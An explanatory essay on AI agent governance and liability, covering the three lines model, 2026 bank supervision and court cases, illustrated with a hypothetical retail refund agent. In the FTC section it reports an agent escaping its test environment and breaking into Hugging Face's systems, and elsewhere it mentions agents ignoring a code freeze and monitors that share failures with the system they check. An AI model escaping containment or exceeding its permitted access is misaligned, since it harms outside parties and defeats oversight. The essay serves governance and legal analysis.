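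Managers therefore depend heavily on guidance. Even before agents, the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report* found many of them unsure what "reasonable steps" meant in their business. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year what it expects of managers when AI causes harm. On October 19 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice on subjects including governance and accountability (LawFuel, *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI*, 2026). A month later, the lawyer David Rundle complained that these examples did little to clarify what the regulator expects (Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026).

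The uncertainty grows as people do less of the work. According to Aveni, the Mills Review found that the regime works well while humans operate, collaborate with or advise an AI system. It comes under strain when they only approve or observe, because firms then struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control. The refund agent is already at this point, since people only approve what it does.

The regime doesn't apply to an ordinary retailer, but the retailer could copy its main features by naming one executive for the refund agent, writing down what she answers for, and asking what steps she took. This would also help the junior supervisor. To show that she had taken reasonable steps, the executive would need evidence that the supervisor had the time to check the agent's decisions and the power to stop it.

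## Does the three lines model work for agents?

An executive who is accountable for an agent needs other people to tell her honestly how it is doing. Many large companies organize that work with the three lines model, in which some people run the business and manage its risks, others challenge them, and internal auditors check both. Banks used the model long before AI agents existed, and a bank or large retailer that starts using agents will probably try to fit them into it before creating something new.

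### The board, management and internal audit

The best-known version of the model comes from *The IIA's Three Lines Model*, a position paper by a professional body, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). The board, at the top, answers to shareholders, customers and others for its oversight of the organization, decides how much risk to accept, and delegates the work to management.

The first two lines are part of management. People in first-line roles provide the organization's products and services and manage the risks of that work. People in second-line roles, such as compliance officers and information security specialists, contribute expertise, monitor what the business does and challenge it. Internal audit is the third line and is separate from management. Auditors give the board and management an independent opinion on whether the organization manages its risks well. The board hires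 and fires the head of audit, and can meet that person without managers present.

The IIA means the lines as roles rather than departments, so one team, or even one person, can hold both first-line and second-line roles. Everyone works at the same time, so the numbers don't indicate a sequence. Support functions such as human resources count as first line unless their work is specifically about risk.

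Responsibility for managing risk always stays with the first line. Even at banks that must by law give their risk staff a direct reporting line to the board, the managers who run the business remain responsible for its risks. The head of customer service therefore can't hand over responsibility for the risk of wrong refunds by getting a compliance officer to sign a form.

The second line is never fully independent of management, whoever it reports to, because its advice and challenge are part of how managers reach decisions. A risk officer who helped choose the refund agent's $200 limit is not a neutral judge of it. Auditors have to be neutral, so the IIA expects them to stay out of management decisions and not to give assurance on anything they run or recently ran.

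### From banks to AI companies

Nobody is sure where the three lines model came from. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) mentions theories that it began in the military, in sport or in quality control. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervision, suggested a similar approach in 1999. The first explicit mention was probably in 2003, in either a report by the UK's Financial Services Authority or a paper by Roman Kräussl.

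The model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators started recommending it. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organization followed it. In a 2021 survey of heads of audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, the figure was 88% overall and 96% among financial institutions.

Schuett proposes the three lines model for companies that develop the most advanced AI, such as OpenAI and Google, which did not appear to be using it when he wrote. The managers in charge of a research project or product would form the first line, under a single executive, because splitting the top job between several people can dilute responsibility. Risk, legal and compliance teams would form the second. He advises against giving second-line work to safety or ethics teams, which rarely think of themselves as managing risk.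 Internal auditors would form the third line. They could also bring in a red team to attack a system and look for weaknesses that everyone else had missed.

He argues mainly that the model would expose risks that nobody covers, for instance because two teams each assume the other is dealing with them. It would also reveal controls that look good on paper but fail in practice, and give the board a source of information other than the executives it oversees.

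Most of this also applies to companies that only deploy agents. The holiday refunds case shows the kind of gap Schuett has in mind, since customer service could easily have assumed the platform team was testing the holiday rules. But the first line has less power at these companies. A developer's researchers can retrain a model that behaves badly, while the retailer can only change the model's instructions, permissions and limits, or stop using it.

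### The refund agent in all three lines

Antonella Serine, co-founder of the governance software vendor KLA Digital, lists practical questions for each line in *Is the Three Lines Model Still Valid in the Agentic Era?* (2026), and the questions fit the refund agent well.

The business has to decide whether the agent drafts, recommends or acts, which data it must not use, and what should pause it. For example, the head of customer service might let the agent issue refunds up to $200 but only recommend larger ones, bar it from seeing full card numbers, and have it pause once it has paid out $150,000 in a day. Serine wants someone in the business to be able to say in plain English where the system stops and a person must decide, which a goal like "improve the returns experience" does not do.

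The retailer's risk officer then looks for risks that these limits don't cover. They all guard against the agent paying too much or seeing too much, so he asks the head of customer service how she would know if it paid too little. She wouldn't, because her reports, like the junior supervisor's dashboard, show only payments. He asks for a daily refusal rate, and for a review whenever the rate moves by more than a fifth from its usual level.

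He also requires the platform team to keep evidence for each decision: the shopper's message, the order details the agent read, the policy wording in force and the model version. He decides in advance that a new model or any edit to the returns policy, however small, requires new tests.

Suppose the agent normally refuses 8% of requests, and the vendor's new model wrongly refuses another 10%, so the refusal rate more than doubles on the first day. Under the risk officer's threshold, somebody has to look at the agent that evening, and the holiday problem lasts a day or two instead of two weeks.

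Serine has the second line set the conditions for intervention. But if the risk officer picks the threshold, the head of customer service may treat any number below it as safe and blame the risk officer for any failure there. It would fit the IIA's version of the model better if the head of customer service proposed the threshold and the risk officer challenged it.

The auditors later test whether all this happened. One picks a $180 refund from March and a refusal from December, and traces each from the shopper's message, through the data the agent read and the rule it applied, to the payment or rejection. Serine would have the auditor check that the company can identify the business owner, any reviewer, the route for raising problems and the reason for any override. The logs also have to make sense to someone who isn't an engineer.

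The auditor should also check the risk officer's work. If the refusal alert went off on December 12, the auditor should find out who read it and what they did. If an executive told them to wait until after Christmas, the board needs to know, and internal audit can tell it directly.

A small retailer with no internal auditors could pay an outside firm to trace a few dozen cases, although Schuett warns that external auditors may lack context and usually examine a company at only one point in time.

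### Where the model strains

The platform team is hard to assign to one line. It runs agents, which is first-line work, but it also writes the rules on logins, permissions and logs that every agent must follow, which looks like second-line work. The IIA allows a team to do both. But if the platform team sets the standard for permissions, grants the permissions and reports on whether they meet the standard, nobody challenges its work.

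Schuett places a legal team in the first line if it decides what the company does to comply, and in the second if it only advises. By that test, the platform team is mostly first line because it decides what an agent can reach. The security team's permissions gatekeeper is too, even though companies usually think of security as second line. Someone who grants no access, perhaps a technology risk officer, should then set the minimum standard for permissions and check a few against it. This is worth doing because of cases like the Kiro interruption, where the fault was in a shared control that the engineers using the agent probably didn't set.

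Vendors can also change a model between audits. Serine notes that controls an auditor tested in January may no longer describe the system in April. A random sample from the whole year can easily miss a fault that lasts only a short time. In the holiday case, the new model wrongly refuses one request in ten for two weeks. If requests arrive evenly through the year, about four in a thousand are wrongly refused. Auditors who draw 60 cases at random from the whole year have about a 21% chance of picking at least one of them. If they draw 60 cases from the two weeks after the model changed, the chance is above 99%.

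The retailer's auditors should therefore sample after each model change as well as once a year, which costs little extra. But the retailer may not know when the model has changed unless its contract requires the supplier to tell it.

The second line's lack of skill is harder to fix. Schuett summarizes a 2015 criticism of the model in banks by Arndorfer and Minto, who found that second-line staff often lacked the expertise to challenge the business. He also cites Zhivitskaya's criticism that risk staff might not realize they see only what the business chooses to show them. Agents probably make both problems worse, because the people who understand how an agent works tend to be on the platform team, and a risk officer who depends on them for an explanation is poorly placed to dispute it.

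Some useful challenges require no technical skill. The risk officer found the gap in the refund agent's limits by asking about refusals, and Serine thinks auditors don't need to reverse-engineer every model. But finding other weaknesses requires someone who can read the configuration. A risk officer at PocketOS could have asked sensible questions without learning how much the founder's token could delete. Mannix (2026), in *Why AI agents are like staff you can’t trust*, argues that the uncertainty in these systems requires risk managers to be more adversarial. In practice, that would mean hiring at least one person who can try to break an agent, and paying them enough to keep them from moving to the platform team.

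Companies may try to fill the gap with more AI. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* links this idea to limits on how much people can review. Using automated monitors creates a specific problem for the three lines model. Certavixx Technologies, a technology vendor, told the Financial Stability Board that when a monitor shares models, data or other dependencies with the system it evaluates, the challenge it is supposed to provide disappears unnoticed.

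Suppose the risk officer uses a second agent to check the refund agent's refusals. He owns it and it reports to him, so the company's chart places it in the second line. But it runs on the same vendor's new model, reads the same returns policy and overlooks the same holiday extension, so it marks thousands of wrong refusals as correct. The lines separate people by what they decide and whom they report to, which doesn't prevent two agents from misreading a sentence in the same way. A monitor built on another company's model would help, though it could still misread a badly worded policy. Complaint numbers would be a good second check, because a shopper can notice a missing $90 refund without a language model.

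### The case for keeping the model, and its critics

Serine accepts that many three-lines diagrams become less reliable once AI carries out steps in a process instead of just drafting text, but she still thinks the model works. In her view, companies have put the lines in policies and committee slides, when the business, risk staff and auditors should be working inside the process where the agent acts. She argues from experience and offers no data, and companies that took her advice would have more reason to buy software like her company's.

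Earlier critics questioned more than where the lines were drawn. A common complaint was that the model blurred responsibility. As Davies and Zhivitskaya, quoted by Schuett, put it, "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". The UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that this had happened in banks and that the model had given them a false sense of security. It also found that risk, compliance and audit staff had lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in revenue. The Commission wanted named individuals to be accountable, which led to the Senior Managers Regime.

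Arndorfer and Minto pointed to incentives at banks, which had rewarded first-line staff more for profit than for caution. They also said that second-line staff worked too closely with first-line staff and picked up their attitudes.

Serine's reforms would reduce the blurring a lot. If the head of customer service has written down where the agent must stop, and the risk officer has a record of asking about refusals, it is fairly clear who failed to do what. The reforms would do less about status and incentives. An agent that replaces most of a refunds department saves money every day, and the manager who introduced it gets the credit. A risk officer who wants to pause it in December needs the same protection as the junior supervisor, and the three lines model doesn't provide it.

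No one knows how well the model works, either. Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk. Most of the evidence is about internal audit. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited units in the same company. This is encouraging, but it is only a measure of perception. A study of Denmark's 500 largest companies linked first-line and second-line practices to better financial performance, but the causation could run the other way, because profitable companies can afford more risk staff.

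The financial crisis is weak evidence against the model, as Schuett acknowledges, because banks may have applied it badly. He also doubts that the alternatives are better. Arndorfer and Minto proposed a fourth line of supervisors and external auditors, but with more lines, more people can assume that someone else is checking. Even Davies and Zhivitskaya considered the model the most carefully worked out system of its kind.

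A company with agents should probably keep the three jobs separate without treating the separation as proof that anyone is accountable.

### What banks and supervisors said in 2026

Banks have a lot of experience with the three lines model, so trouble with agents might show up there early. *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that industry participants told the Bank of England in February that traditional ways of validating and controlling models were under strain as agents moved into core processes. By September, the view from a risk conference was that the models were capable but banks lacked the platforms and governance to run agents safely, according to *Agentic risk management could arrive ‘sooner than we think’* (Lipsky, 2026).

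It is unclear how many agents banks run. In *An agentic bank?*, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise skepticism about banks' claims to have adopted AI, because there is no clear definition of adoption and no good way to measure the return.

Some regulators have moved away from the idea that a person should check each output. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, suggested in May that keeping overall accountability matters more. This is close to the IIA's first line, where a manager answers for the whole process, including decisions she did not see.

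The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft from June, lists twelve practices that financial institutions can choose from. They include defining responsibilities across the organization, building staff skills, and matching human oversight to an agent's autonomy and risk. The practices are not a standard, and the FSB does not want to prescribe how firms use AI. The industry had few objections, and GFMA (2026), an association for global financial markets firms, called the practices "well positioned" to deal with new risks from agents. The FSB published its final report in October, still with twelve practices (Lai, 2026, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*).

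The Reuters article *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. One senior executive at a large European bank worried about major damage to banking and markets within six months.

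US guidance on model risk, which sets out how banks should test and control their quantitative models, does not cover agents. Three federal regulators, including the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced the 2011 version on April 17, 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says that generative and agentic AI are outside the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving." The regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of both.

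Because of the exclusion, the guidance covers only part of some processes. The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates. If a bank's lending agent calls a conventional credit-scoring model and then rejects the applicant based on the score, the guidance covers the scoring model but not the agent.

The guidance is not binding even for the models it covers, and the OCC won't criticize a bank for departing from it. The new version may also have loosened the separation between the three lines. RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website relaying an analysis by the law firm Orrick, reports that the guidance no longer prescribes separate reporting lines for model validators or lists specific tasks for internal audit.

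American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complained that bankers would have to work out for themselves how to handle agents. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May that banks were relying on their existing risk frameworks for AI (Quartz, 2026). At many banks, that framework is presumably the three lines model.

The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4 with a framework for its examiners. OCC (2026) calls AI "super intelligence", following a recent executive order, and applies mainly to generative AI and agents. Examiners should focus more on the consequences of a failure than on how advanced the technology is. A simple agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with drafting, so a bank's version of the refund agent would deserve more attention than its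 research assistant.

Much of the OCC's framework would be familiar to anyone who works with the three lines. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists accountable executives and owners for each use, a full inventory, and documentation that the bank updates after material changes. Internal audit and independent challenge have a separate section. The degree of independence needed in testing can vary with the possible consequences and with how much the bank relies on a model that its vendor keeps updating.

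But as Morrison Foerster notes, the framework creates no new requirements or expectations for banks. The OCC still wants banks to identify and control risks from agents under their ordinary risk management, so an examiner has grounds to ask about an agent that nobody has tested independently. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have similar material. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group published questions and risk tiers for examiners in September.

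Examiners' power to act on a poor answer is in dispute. Federal regulators recently made it harder for their staff to criticize banks formally and to escalate that criticism. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants the regulators to scrap those policies, which she warned could obstruct oversight of growing risks from AI.

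## Who is liable when an agent harms someone outside the firm?

Contracts can divide a loss between a business and its vendor, but they don't bind consumers or regulators, as PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) notes, summarizing an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. A shopper who is owed $90 never agreed to the vendor's liability cap, and how the retailer divides work among its three lines doesn't matter to her. If she sues, a court will apply the general law on contracts, negligence or consumer protection.

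Courts have decided very few cases about AI agents that take actions. The best-known rulings concern a chatbot, search summaries and software that screens job applicants, so applying them to software that moves money takes some guesswork.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot suggested that Moffatt could travel on a regular ticket and apply for the lower fare afterwards. It also linked to a page on the airline's site that contradicted this advice, according to DWW's *BC tribunal finds Air Canada liable for inaccurate advice*. Air Canada refused the discount.

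In February 2024, Moffatt won a claim against Air Canada for negligent misrepresentation at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. As the law firm Lerners explains, the claim had five elements: Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, its chatbot gave untrue or misleading information, the airline was negligent in not taking reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate, Moffatt relied on the information, and Moffatt lost money as a result. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) puts the damages at $650.88.

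Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The first phrase is the tribunal's paraphrase, though people often quote it as the airline's own words.

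The ruling carries little weight as precedent. In a message to other legal academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling "a low-level decision" that analyzed the problem rather superficially. Because the claim depended on negligence, the ruling also leaves open whether Air Canada would have been liable if it had tested its chatbot carefully and the chatbot had still made a rare mistake.

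That gap matters less for refunds, because if the returns policy is part of the contract of sale, the retailer owes the shopper her $90 no matter how carefully it tested the agent. Negligence matters more to people who have no contract with the retailer, such as someone whose address the agent gives to a stranger.

### Google's AI summaries

A German case from 2026 was about a Munich publishing house's reputation. Google's autocomplete suggested searching for the publisher's name together with the German word for "scam". Google's AI overview answered that search with a yes, listed the publisher's supposed tricks, such as luring customers into subscriptions they didn't know they had bought, and advised readers what to do. The system had confused the publisher with other companies. One source it cited, a law firm's warning, didn't mention the publisher.

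On May 28 the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making most of these claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. German law distinguishes between people who violate someone's rights themselves and people who only contribute to a third party's violation. Courts had treated ordinary search engines as contributors, which had to act only after someone notified them of an obvious violation. The Munich court instead treated the overview as Google's own statement, so the publisher didn't have to prove that Google was at fault.

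The overview had reworded and restructured the search results, and it included claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court thought Google could check such claims against those pages. Courts had protected search engines because nobody could navigate the internet without them, but people can manage without AI overviews.

Google replied that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, where a false headline that readers can understand on its own may be unlawful even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the headline.

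The court also worried that victims might have no one to sue. The websites that Google's system drew on had never made the false claims. If Google only had to act on obvious violations, a company harmed by a false but plausible claim would have no adequate remedy against anyone.

Google had both developed and deployed the system, so the court didn't have to decide which role made it liable. It held Google responsible because Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and because only Google could influence the algorithms. If the retailer used a vendor's model to summarize customer reviews, it would be offering AI to users without controlling the algorithms. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, thinks the principle covers any company that places a generative system between itself and the public. German law may be moving that way, but this case didn't involve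 a company that deployed a system developed by someone else.

The order is an interim injunction and awards no damages. Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). According to Vetrugno, courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have reached similar conclusions under other branches of German law, though the Frankfurt court accepted this kind of liability only in principle. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, whose decision will carry more weight than any of these rulings.

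### When the vendor is the employer's agent

In law, an "agent" is a person or company that acts on behalf of someone else. One question in *Mobley v. Workday* is whether a software vendor can be an agent in this older sense.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and didn't get any of them. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. He sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

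The US statutes Mobley relied on apply to employers, and they define "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday* (July 2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the federal claims proceed on that basis. She reasoned that Workday's customers had allegedly delegated to it a job employers traditionally do themselves, rejecting applicants or moving them forward, and that the software allegedly did more than apply the employers' criteria mechanically. She found nothing in the statutes that distinguished between delegating a job to software and delegating it to a person.

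At the hearing, Judge Lin described a hypothetical vendor that sells employers a tool, knowing it will screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers don't know this, so they haven't discriminated intentionally. Unless the vendor counts as their agent, it seems nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. Like the Munich court, Lin read the law so that someone could be held liable.

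In the order, the employers' alleged agent is Workday itself, which uses its screening tool to do the work. PYMNTS instead describes the tool as the agent. The distinction matters because Workday, unlike its software, can pay damages.

Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reported that Mobley had met the "low bar" for a nationwide collective claim by applicants aged 40 or over. Workday then argued that the age discrimination statute doesn't protect job applicants from neutral policies that hurt older people more. HR Dive reported that Lin wasn't persuaded that a recent Supreme Court decision had changed the law on this point.

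On June 22, 2026, a California federal court ruled that Workday's liability under the state's discrimination law doesn't depend on whether its customers are liable (Maatman, Brown and Underwood of the law firm Duane Morris, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). A vendor acting as an employer's agent is directly liable for its own part in the employer's regulated activities, so it could in principle be liable when the employer isn't.

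Workday asked the court on November 10 to reject the proposed class actions and break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company calls itself a software vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". Customers switch on and configure the features themselves, so Workday argues that a court would have to decide job by job whether the company had acted as the customer's agent. It also argues that applicants reported the same outcomes at the 112 employers that used a challenged feature as at nearly 500 that didn't.

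The court will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has found that Workday discriminated against anyone, or that it was an employer's agent.

### New statutes in California and the EU

California law rules out the argument that the tribunal attributed to Air Canada. Since January 1, 2026, under *Civil Code section 1714.46* (AB 316), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

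The prohibition, which the law firm Baker Botts calls "narrow but targeted", removes one defense and doesn't create a new right to sue. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it. They can also present evidence that someone else was at fault, according to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws.

The foreseeability defense could allow the retailer to make part of the prohibited argument anyway. The retailer can't argue that the agent acted by itself, but it can argue that no reasonable company would have expected the agent to act as it did. The two arguments can sound very similar when an agent chooses its own methods. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's view that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the AI can be explained. A court might answer that the retailer only had to foresee the general kind of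 mistake. Any company should by now expect a language model to misapply a policy occasionally.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market on or after December 9, 2026. Product liability law requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by their defective products, even if the manufacturer was careful. The revised directive explicitly counts software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs on a remote server.

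A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. Manufacturers remain liable for defects that arise after the sale from things they still control, such as updates, so a vendor couldn't defend a dangerous new model by showing that the old one was safe. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can become liable as a manufacturer. A contract can't exclude liability to the injured person.

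The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, they presume that the product was defective. When technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

However, only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, or the loss of data that they don't use for work. Someone could claim if an agent deleted their family photos, but not over a missing refund. The directive would not have helped PocketOS either, because the company lost business data. Strict liability now applies to software makers, but it rarely covers the financial losses that office agents are most likely to cause.

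### What the FTC has said and done

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well an agent could exploit software vulnerabilities. The agent escaped its test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days, and that no person individually directed any of them.

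Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said at a Reuters event on September 25 that the agency should enforce existing law before anyone writes new law. In his view, companies that talk about agents as if they were people are trying to avoid liability. He said that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?"

His comparison fits an agent that does what its user asked, but it fits less well when an agent ignores a code freeze or searches for a password. In those cases, a company can still be liable for the access it gave the agent and the checks it left out, rather than for an instruction.

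Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story." Zweifel-Keegan concludes in the opinion column *A view from DC* that companies will in practice need tamper-proof logs of who authorized each task and what limits applied. That may be good advice, but no FTC rule requires such logs, and a chair's remarks at an event don't bind a court.

Ferguson was more lenient toward developers in 2024, when he was a commissioner. He dissented when the FTC penalized Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that the agency had to prove substantial injury that consumers couldn't avoid, and that it shouldn't punish a developer because other people could misuse a general-purpose tool. The FTC vacated the Rytr order in late 2025, after he became chair.

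The FTC has since opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The investigation reportedly covers safety controls for agents, the handling of consumers' data, and incidents in which agents operated outside their test environments. In October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the CBS News report *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The investigation doesn't necessarily conflict with Ferguson's position on Rytr, because in the Hugging Face break-in OpenAI was running the agent itself, which made it the user as well as the developer. The FTC has not announced any findings.

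### Hacking laws and intent

The Hugging Face case would be harder to prosecute as hacking. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, agreed in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee that agents' actions aren't independent of the people who create them. But the main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer.

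OpenAI instructed its agent to exploit weaknesses and relied on a test environment that failed to contain it. If nobody at OpenAI meant the agent to enter Hugging Face's systems, a prosecutor would struggle to identify a person with the necessary intent. The prosecutor couldn't rely on the agent's goal instead, because the law doesn't treat an agent as a person.

This gives companies a bad incentive to know less about how their agents pursue goals, because ignorance makes it easier to deny that they intended a break-in. Legislators could make it an offense to run an agent while knowingly ignoring a serious risk that it will break into other people's systems. Without such a change, Hugging Face would probably have to rely on a claim that doesn't require intent, such as negligence.

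The same statute is easier to apply when a company wants its agent to enter a system. Perplexity, an AI company, offered a shopping agent that logged into users' Amazon accounts at their request. In March 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked the agent because Amazon hadn't authorized its access and the users' permission wasn't enough. Perplexity intended the agent to log in, so the dispute was about whose permission counted. The case is now before an appeals court.

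Product liability claims over AI are also reaching US courts, though more slowly. PYMNTS reports that Florida's attorney general is suing OpenAI on the theory that an AI product can be defectively designed or lack proper warnings.

These authorities differ in how settled they are and in whom they make responsible.

| Authority | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Small-claims ruling | The deployer |
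| Munich ruling on AI overviews | Interim injunction; Google said it would appeal | Google, as developer and deployer |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | Pending; the court has ruled only that claims may proceed | The vendor |
| AB 316 | In force | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies from December 9 | The software's maker, or a company that substantially modifies it |
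| Ferguson's remarks | Statement of opinion | Whoever gives the agent its task |
| FTC investigation | Open; no findings | Two developers and an evaluator |
| Amazon's case against Perplexity | Temporary order, under appeal | The agent's supplier |
| Florida's case against OpenAI | Pending | The developer |

### Should the deployer or the developer pay?

The simplest proposal is to make deployers liable for what their agents do. In the essay *AI and Liability*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) argue that an AI agent is an agent of whoever deploys it and that the law should treat it as one. A company is bound by contracts its human representatives sign and is liable for errors in summaries its human writers produce. If using AI let the company escape those duties, it would have a reason to replace people with AI even when the AI did worse work.

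Liability on this scale could be expensive. Schneier and Sanders estimate that Google produces 16,000 false summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and 5 trillion searches a year. That estimate is too high because it assumes that every search produces an AI overview, but even a small fraction of it would mean many potential claims. They think it would be good if Google had to improve the system until harmful errors were very rare.

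The comparison with human employees has a legal weakness, because software has no duty of care. When a clerk carelessly harms someone, a court can find that the clerk broke a duty of care and make the employer pay. If an agent causes the harm, a court would have to ask whether the company itself was careless, as the tribunal did with Air Canada, or judge the agent's behavior as if a person had done the same thing. Only the second approach would make deployers pay for mistakes they took reasonable care to prevent.

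Contracts that an agent makes by itself raise a similar problem. Reed and colleagues refer to a model law from the UN's trade law commission that makes the user of an automated system responsible for its transactions, unless the other side knew, or should have realized, that the system was acting in an unintended way. A shopper could probably keep a $20 goodwill credit that the refund agent wasn't supposed to offer, but probably not an $18,000 refund for a $180 lamp.

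Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, also holds the agent's owner ultimately responsible, but he doesn't base this on the law. Under his "Downstream Principle", whoever receives a service chooses whether to accept it. The language model may recommend a foolish action, but the agent's software doesn't have to carry it out, and the owner didn't have to run that agent. Taken further, this reasoning would make the end user ultimately responsible for relying on the service. The Munich court rejected a version of that argument from Google, which said that users could check its answers. Accepting a service is also a poor basis for blame when the recipient can't see the fault.

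The main argument for putting more liability on developers is that only they can change the model, and one flaw in it can affect every company that uses it. A small retailer can't inspect the model, and if the retailer goes bankrupt, harmed customers may get nothing. But a developer that had to pay for every misuse would probably restrict what all its customers could do, including the careful ones. Ferguson made a similar objection in the Rytr case.

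Reed and colleagues would divide responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, while keeping the organization that uses the AI primarily responsible. They draw on Fraser and Suzor, who argue that it makes sense to hold a party accountable only if it has both knowledge and control. Microsoft, which sells AI models and agent platforms, funded the project behind the paper, although the proposal would extend regulation to companies like Microsoft.

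Dividing responsibility this way seems fair, but it would work badly for someone who is owed $90, because she can't pay experts to establish what each company knew. It makes more sense for the retailer to pay her at once and argue with its vendor afterwards.

### Who could have prevented the harm most cheaply?

Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar, proposed a different test in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), under which the law should generally place the cost of an accident on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply. A company that has to pay for accidents will prevent those that cost less to prevent than to pay for. Liability therefore prevents the most harm for the money when it falls on the company that can prevent accidents most cheaply.

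For example, suppose the vendor's new model misreads dates written with the day first, so agents refuse valid refunds. The vendor has 1,000 customers. A new model has a 10% chance of having a flaw like this, which would cost each customer's shoppers $20,000 on average. The expected harm is $2,000 per customer, or $2 million in total. The vendor could find and fix the flaw for $500,000, while each customer would have to spend $5,000 on its own tests, or $5 million in total.

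If only the deployers are liable, none of them will test, because testing costs each deployer $5,000 and saves it an average of $2,000. The vendor has no direct reason to test either. If the vendor is liable, it will spend $500,000 on testing to avoid paying $2 million.

The customers could in theory solve this by paying the vendor $500 each to run the test, but most accept standard terms, and they can't easily see whether the vendor ran it.

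Responsibility for the holiday refunds fault is harder to assign. The vendor couldn't reasonably test its model against 1,000 different returns policies, but the retailer could test its own for $5,000 if it knew the model was changing. Telling customers about the change would have cost the vendor almost nothing. The cheapest way to prevent the harm was therefore for the vendor to give notice and the retailer to run the test. The retailer should bear the loss if it ignored a notice, but the vendor should bear most of it if it changed the model without telling anyone.

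When an agent causes harm by using a permission it didn't need, that is usually a reason to hold the deployer liable. Suppose the refund agent's login lets it charge shoppers' saved cards as well as refund them, and after misreading a batch of messages it charges 300 people $90 each. The platform team could have prevented this $27,000 mistake in ten minutes by removing the permission to charge cards. The vendor would have had to study the retailer's payment system to know the permission was unnecessary.

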